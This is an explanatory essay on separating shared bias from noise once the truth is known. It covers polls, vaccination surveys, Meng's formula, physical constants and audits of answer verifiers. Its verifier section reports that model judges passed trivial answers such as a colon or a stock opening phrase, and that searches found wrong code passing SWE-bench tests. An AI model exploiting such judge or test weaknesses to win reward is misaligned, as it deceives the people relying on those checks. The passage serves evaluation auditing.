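In a much larger experiment, described in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) asked 2,532 people to position a bucket to catch coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements supplied the volatility, and wind that blew the coins off course supplied the noise. More encouragingly, people on average raised their learning rates when the bird moved more and lowered them when the wind was stronger, which replicated an earlier experiment by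 Piray and Daw. The story may have helped by telling people there were two separate causes. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* reports other experiments that found no general fall in learning rates when noise was high.

The average also hid large differences between people. Fang and Piray classified 526 people as responding clearly and correctly to both causes. Another 349 responded correctly to volatility but raised their learning rates when noise increased, as if the noise were change. Another 315 made the opposite mistake, and the rest fit none of the three groups. Some people probably landed in a group by chance, because the researchers selected extreme values from imprecise individual estimates.

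People who mistook noise for change scored higher for anxiety and depression than those who mistook change for noise, while the second group scored higher for gambling and related problems. But across the whole sample, how people responded to noise was unrelated to their anxiety and depression scores, so the evidence linking those scores to mistaking noise for change is weak.

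## Cases in which the truth later became known

People who rely on feedback they cannot check sometimes learn the right answer later, when voters go to the polls, a health agency counts injections, or physicists build a better instrument. Anyone who kept the old estimates can then check how accurate they were.

Comparing a single estimate with the truth rarely shows whether its error came from bias or noise. Suppose a poll of 800 people puts a candidate at 52 percent and the candidate then gets 49. The poll's standard error was about 1.8 points, so the 3-point miss could easily be chance. Now suppose ten such polls averaged 52 percent. If their errors were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 0.6 points, and a 3-point miss would be very unlikely. Most of the miss must then be an error that the polls shared. The gap between the average poll and the result therefore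 estimates the shared bias, and the scatter of the polls around their average estimates the noise.

### Election polls

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level US elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaign. Average error changed little over those three weeks, so voters changing their minds probably explains little of the error.

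Pollsters usually report a 95 percent margin of error that covers only chance differences between random samples. For a sample of 800 people, it is about 3.5 points either way. The typical error of the real polls (their root mean squared error) was also 3.5 points, as large as the margin that only 5 percent of errors should exceed.

| Office | Typical error expected from random sampling | Actual typical error | 95% intervals that contained the result | Average size of the shared bias |
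|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 2.1 points | 3.9 points | 74% | 2.3 points |
| President | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 88% | 1.2 points |

The last column comes from a Bayesian model that gives each election its own bias, shared by all its polls, and its own extra variance on top of sampling error. When the researchers tested the model on simulated unbiased polls, it estimated a bias of only about 0.2 points. They also simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual variance. The averages of those polls were still closer to the election results than the real averages were, so extra noise alone cannot explain the errors in the real averages.

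Averaging more polls therefore helps less than the stated margins suggest. If the biases in Senate races are roughly normally distributed, an average size of 2.1 points corresponds to a typical bias of 2.6, which leaves about 2.6 points of noise in each poll. An average of ten polls would typically miss by

√(2.6² + 2.6²/10) ≈ 2.7 points

whereas random sampling alone would give 0.6.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that the polls share an error because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and make similar corrections for people who don't respond. An unexpected turnout can then affect every poll, including those for other offices. In the same state and year, the biases for two different offices had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50.

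If one company's polls always lean slightly towards Republicans, the model treats that lean as noise, like the daily errors that Airy described, because the other polls of the race do not share it. Election-wide biases also cancelled out over the full record, leaving an average error close to zero for both parties. A pollster looking for a lasting partisan bias before 2016 would have found almost none.

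The day before the 2016 election, the *New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85 percent chance of winning. Donald Trump lost the popular vote but did about 2 points better than forecast, and won nearly all the key swing states. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) extends the same model to the 2016 election. It finds a much larger bias than in previous presidential elections and traces a sizeable part of the increase to the high number of undecided voters.

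The polls underestimated Trump in 2020, as they had in 2016. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, count both years as historic misses but warn that estimates of polling bias depend heavily on how long before the election the polls were taken. A poll taken three weeks earlier may have been right about opinion at the time. In their model, opinion drifts from day to day, and the election measures it once, without error. The result shows how people voted, but researchers still need a model of opinion to estimate how wrong an earlier poll was.

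The usual margin of error remains a poor guide to total error. According to *Survey Statistics* (2026), it leaves out errors from failing to reach people, nonresponse, faulty answers and mistakes in the statistical model.

### Surveys of vaccination

Some large surveys gave misleading estimates of COVID-19 vaccine uptake. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose.

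| Survey | Approximate number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

The two largest surveys were only about 3 points apart, so comparing them would have revealed little about how wrong they both were. The smallest survey's intervals were much wider and contained the official figure in 10 of its 11 rounds.

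The official counts also had errors. States reported some injections late, and the health agency typically raised its first figure for a given day by 5 or 6 percent over the next 40 days. Bradley and colleagues used counts that already included many of these revisions. Even if those counts were still wrong by 5 percent in either direction, Delphi–Facebook's overestimate would be between 14 and 20 percentage points.

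### Meng's formula

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of the researchers on that study, had earlier worked out how a sample's error depends on its size and on who responds. Suppose a population has N people and n of them answer a survey. Let R be 1 for a person who answers and 0 for anyone else, and let Y be 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 for an unvaccinated one. Write f for n/N, the share of people who answer. The survey's average is the population average of R × Y divided by f, so its error is

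(average of R × Y − f × average of Y) / f

The top line is the covariance between answering and being vaccinated. It equals their correlation ρ multiplied by their two standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for Y. Substituting these gives Meng's formula:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

This is an identity, so it holds for any unweighted sample, however the researchers collected it. A version for weighted surveys has the same form.

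From 14 to 20 March 2021, Delphi–Facebook collected 249,954 responses and estimated that 46 percent of adults had received a dose. The official figure was 35.2 percent, and there were about 255 million adults. Treating the estimate as a simple average,

σ = √(0.352 × 0.648) = 0.478

√((N − n)/n) = 31.9

ρ = 0.108 / (31.9 × 0.478) = 0.0071

The *effective sample size* is the size of the simple random sample that would be expected to have the same squared error. A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of σ²/m, so

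m = σ² / error² = 0.228 / 0.108² ≈ 20

A quarter of a million answers were about as accurate as a random sample of 20 people. By April the error had grown, and Bradley and colleagues estimated that the effective sample size was below 10. Yet a standard calculation for 249,954 responses gives a margin of error of only 0.2 percentage points.

A correlation of 0.0071 is over a hundred times what random sampling would typically produce in a population of this size. It is small in absolute terms because so few people responded. If we ignore the survey's weights, about 12.8 of every 10,000 vaccinated adults responded, compared with 8.2 of every 10,000 unvaccinated adults, so vaccinated people were about 1.6 times as likely to respond. Collecting ten times as many responses in the same proportions would have left the estimate at 46 percent and the effective sample size at 20.

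The formula does not show where an error comes from. It calculates ρ from the total error, so false answers also affect ρ. The survey's organisers could not have calculated ρ from their responses alone, because they needed the official count to know the error.

Some of the error came from who took part. People with no education beyond high school made up 39 percent of adults but only 21 percent of Delphi–Facebook's weighted sample, and they were less likely to have had a dose. But the Census survey, which corrected for education and race, still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Recruitment seems to have mattered more. Axios–Ipsos recruited people by post and gave tablets to those without internet access. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March rounds using only Delphi–Facebook's variables for age and gender, and that round overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with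 11 for Delphi–Facebook.

A small sample does not guarantee quality either. The researchers examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

The bias also grew quickly from only a few percentage points in January, so the large surveys overstated both the level of vaccination and how fast it was rising. An analyst who measured the bias in January and subtracted it from the surveys' May estimates would have removed only a small part of the error.

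### Physical constants

Physicists measure the same constants repeatedly, with better instruments each time, so they can use later values to check earlier ones. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) cites Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. Fifteen years later, it turned out to be wrong by 0.6 percent, or three times its stated standard deviation. Millikan had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air, so repeating the experiment with that value would have reproduced the error.

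Experiments can agree with one another and still be wrong. Before 1973, six measurements of a number that describes a slight asymmetry in the laws of physics agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and Henrion and Fischhoff knew of no fault in the procedures that could explain the difference.

They summarised such errors with a *surprise index*, the share of estimates whose 98 percent interval does not contain the accepted value. The index should be 2 percent if the intervals are well calibrated. For 306 estimates of the properties of particles, it was 7 percent. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates, it ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

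Experts also publish recommended values, which combine the available evidence and try to account for all uncertainty. According to CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft report from a US government climate programme, the recommended values for the speed of light differed from today's value by more than one standard deviation for about 25 years. Misses that large should occur about a third of the time. Successive recommendations also draw on much of the same evidence, so those 25 years may reflect one persistent mistake instead of many separate ones.

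Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second too low. Earlier in the century, some researchers had taken changes in the measured value as a sign that the speed itself was changing. They could not tell from the readings alone whether the speed of light or the instruments had changed.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. Bailey compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs, dividing each difference by the pair's combined uncertainty. For example, readings of 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20, and their combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the result is 4.

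| Measurements | Pairs more than 2 uncertainties apart | Pairs more than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Expected for normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

The method doesn't need a true value, but it can't detect an error that both measurements share. The figures for physical constants cover only seven quantities, and part of the disagreement comes from Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure.

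The laboratories being compared did not know what result to expect or what the others had found, which may partly explain why they disagreed so much. Bailey notes that researchers in other fields tend to check surprising results more carefully, and that journals may be reluctant to publish them. Closer agreement in those fields could therefore come from better measurements or from stronger expectations. Experience also helped more in some tasks than in others. The six national laboratories with the most measurements had few extreme disagreements over physical standards such as length and mass, but many over chemical analyses such as the amount of mercury in salmon.

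Researchers can also discover an error without a better measurement of the quantity itself. During the first five years of LEP, a large particle collider, physicists did not know that nearby trains were affecting their measurements of the Z boson's mass. Improved monitoring then revealed unexpected changes in the collider's magnetic field, which the physicists traced to electric current leaking from the railway lines.

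### Verifiers and model judges

Researchers can check maths answers at any time, so they can audit the verifiers used to train language models without waiting years for the truth. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent of which were correct. The usual causes of these wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation.

That amounts to about 87,000 correct answers. The share of all correct answers that the verifier rejects also depends on how many it passed. That share would be 18 percent if it had passed 400,000 correct answers, and 47 percent if it had passed only 100,000. An audit of rejections cannot show how many correct answers passed, or how many wrong ones did.

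Another audit tested verifiers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms, such as 1/2 for 0.5. A perfect verifier would have accepted all of the rewrites, but four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on 49.9 percent of the rewrites, so a developer could change the rewards substantially by changing the settings. These rates depend on which rewrites the auditors chose. A model that always writes its answers in the expected form would trigger far fewer of these errors.

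The same audit found the opposite mistake in one verifier, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

Other audits measured both kinds of error, which makes it possible to calculate Youden's J.

| Verifier | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
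| AceMath-7B-RM, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The third verifier was tested differently, so its score is not directly comparable with the others. Still, the table shows that model-based verifiers can be too strict or too lenient, although Gupta and Joshi find that most are too lenient.

Average error rates can also hide inputs that almost always fool a judge. In one test, researchers submitted answers consisting only of a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B passed 80.6 percent of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 14.6 percent, and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent. These are all older models, so the figures are not a guide to current judges.

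Tests for computer code have similar gaps. An automated attacker searched for wrong solutions that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and found them for 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled. That is the rate for a deliberate search, and a model honestly trying to solve the problems would probably produce such solutions less often.

An audit can also go out of date as models improve. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one. Even if it accepted every correct answer from the stronger model, its J for that model would be only 0.17. It also rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter.

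### What past errors predict

Researchers could study these cases because the truth became known, and cases where it never does may be different. Pollsters face an election result every few years and have strong reasons to fix any consistent bias. People who ask about private habits or future intentions get no such correction, so their biases could last much longer. But dramatic failures also attract attention. Millikan's error is famous partly because it was large, and Bradley and colleagues chose surveys that were influential because of their size. These cases show that large shared errors happen, but not how common they are across all feedback.

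A known error on one question also doesn't reveal the error on another. The vaccination surveys asked whether people were willing to be vaccinated, which no official count measured. Bradley and colleagues argue that a sample unrepresentative on one question should no longer be presumed reliable on the rest. But when they tried to correct the figures for willingness and hesitancy, they had to consider several scenarios, because the corrected figures depended on which group the survey had missed.

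Past errors predict the size of the next error better than its direction. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend adding the historical bias and variance to a poll's margin of error. For Senate polls, this would widen a typical margin from about 4 points to about 7. Shlyakhter (1994) proposes a similar adjustment for risk assessments, based on past errors in physical measurements and in forecasts of population and energy use. Both treat the unknown bias of the next case as a random draw from the biases of earlier cases. That is reasonable if the next case resembles the earlier ones, but a margin based on presidential elections up to 2014 would have been too narrow for the larger bias of 2016.

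Once the truth is known, researchers can also use it to correct a survey. From June 2021, AP–NORC weighted its COVID-19 survey responses so that the share of vaccinated people matched the official count. This removed the error on that question and may have reduced errors on related ones. But the survey's vaccination figure would then match the count no matter how unrepresentative the respondents were, so researchers would need a different benchmark to test the survey.
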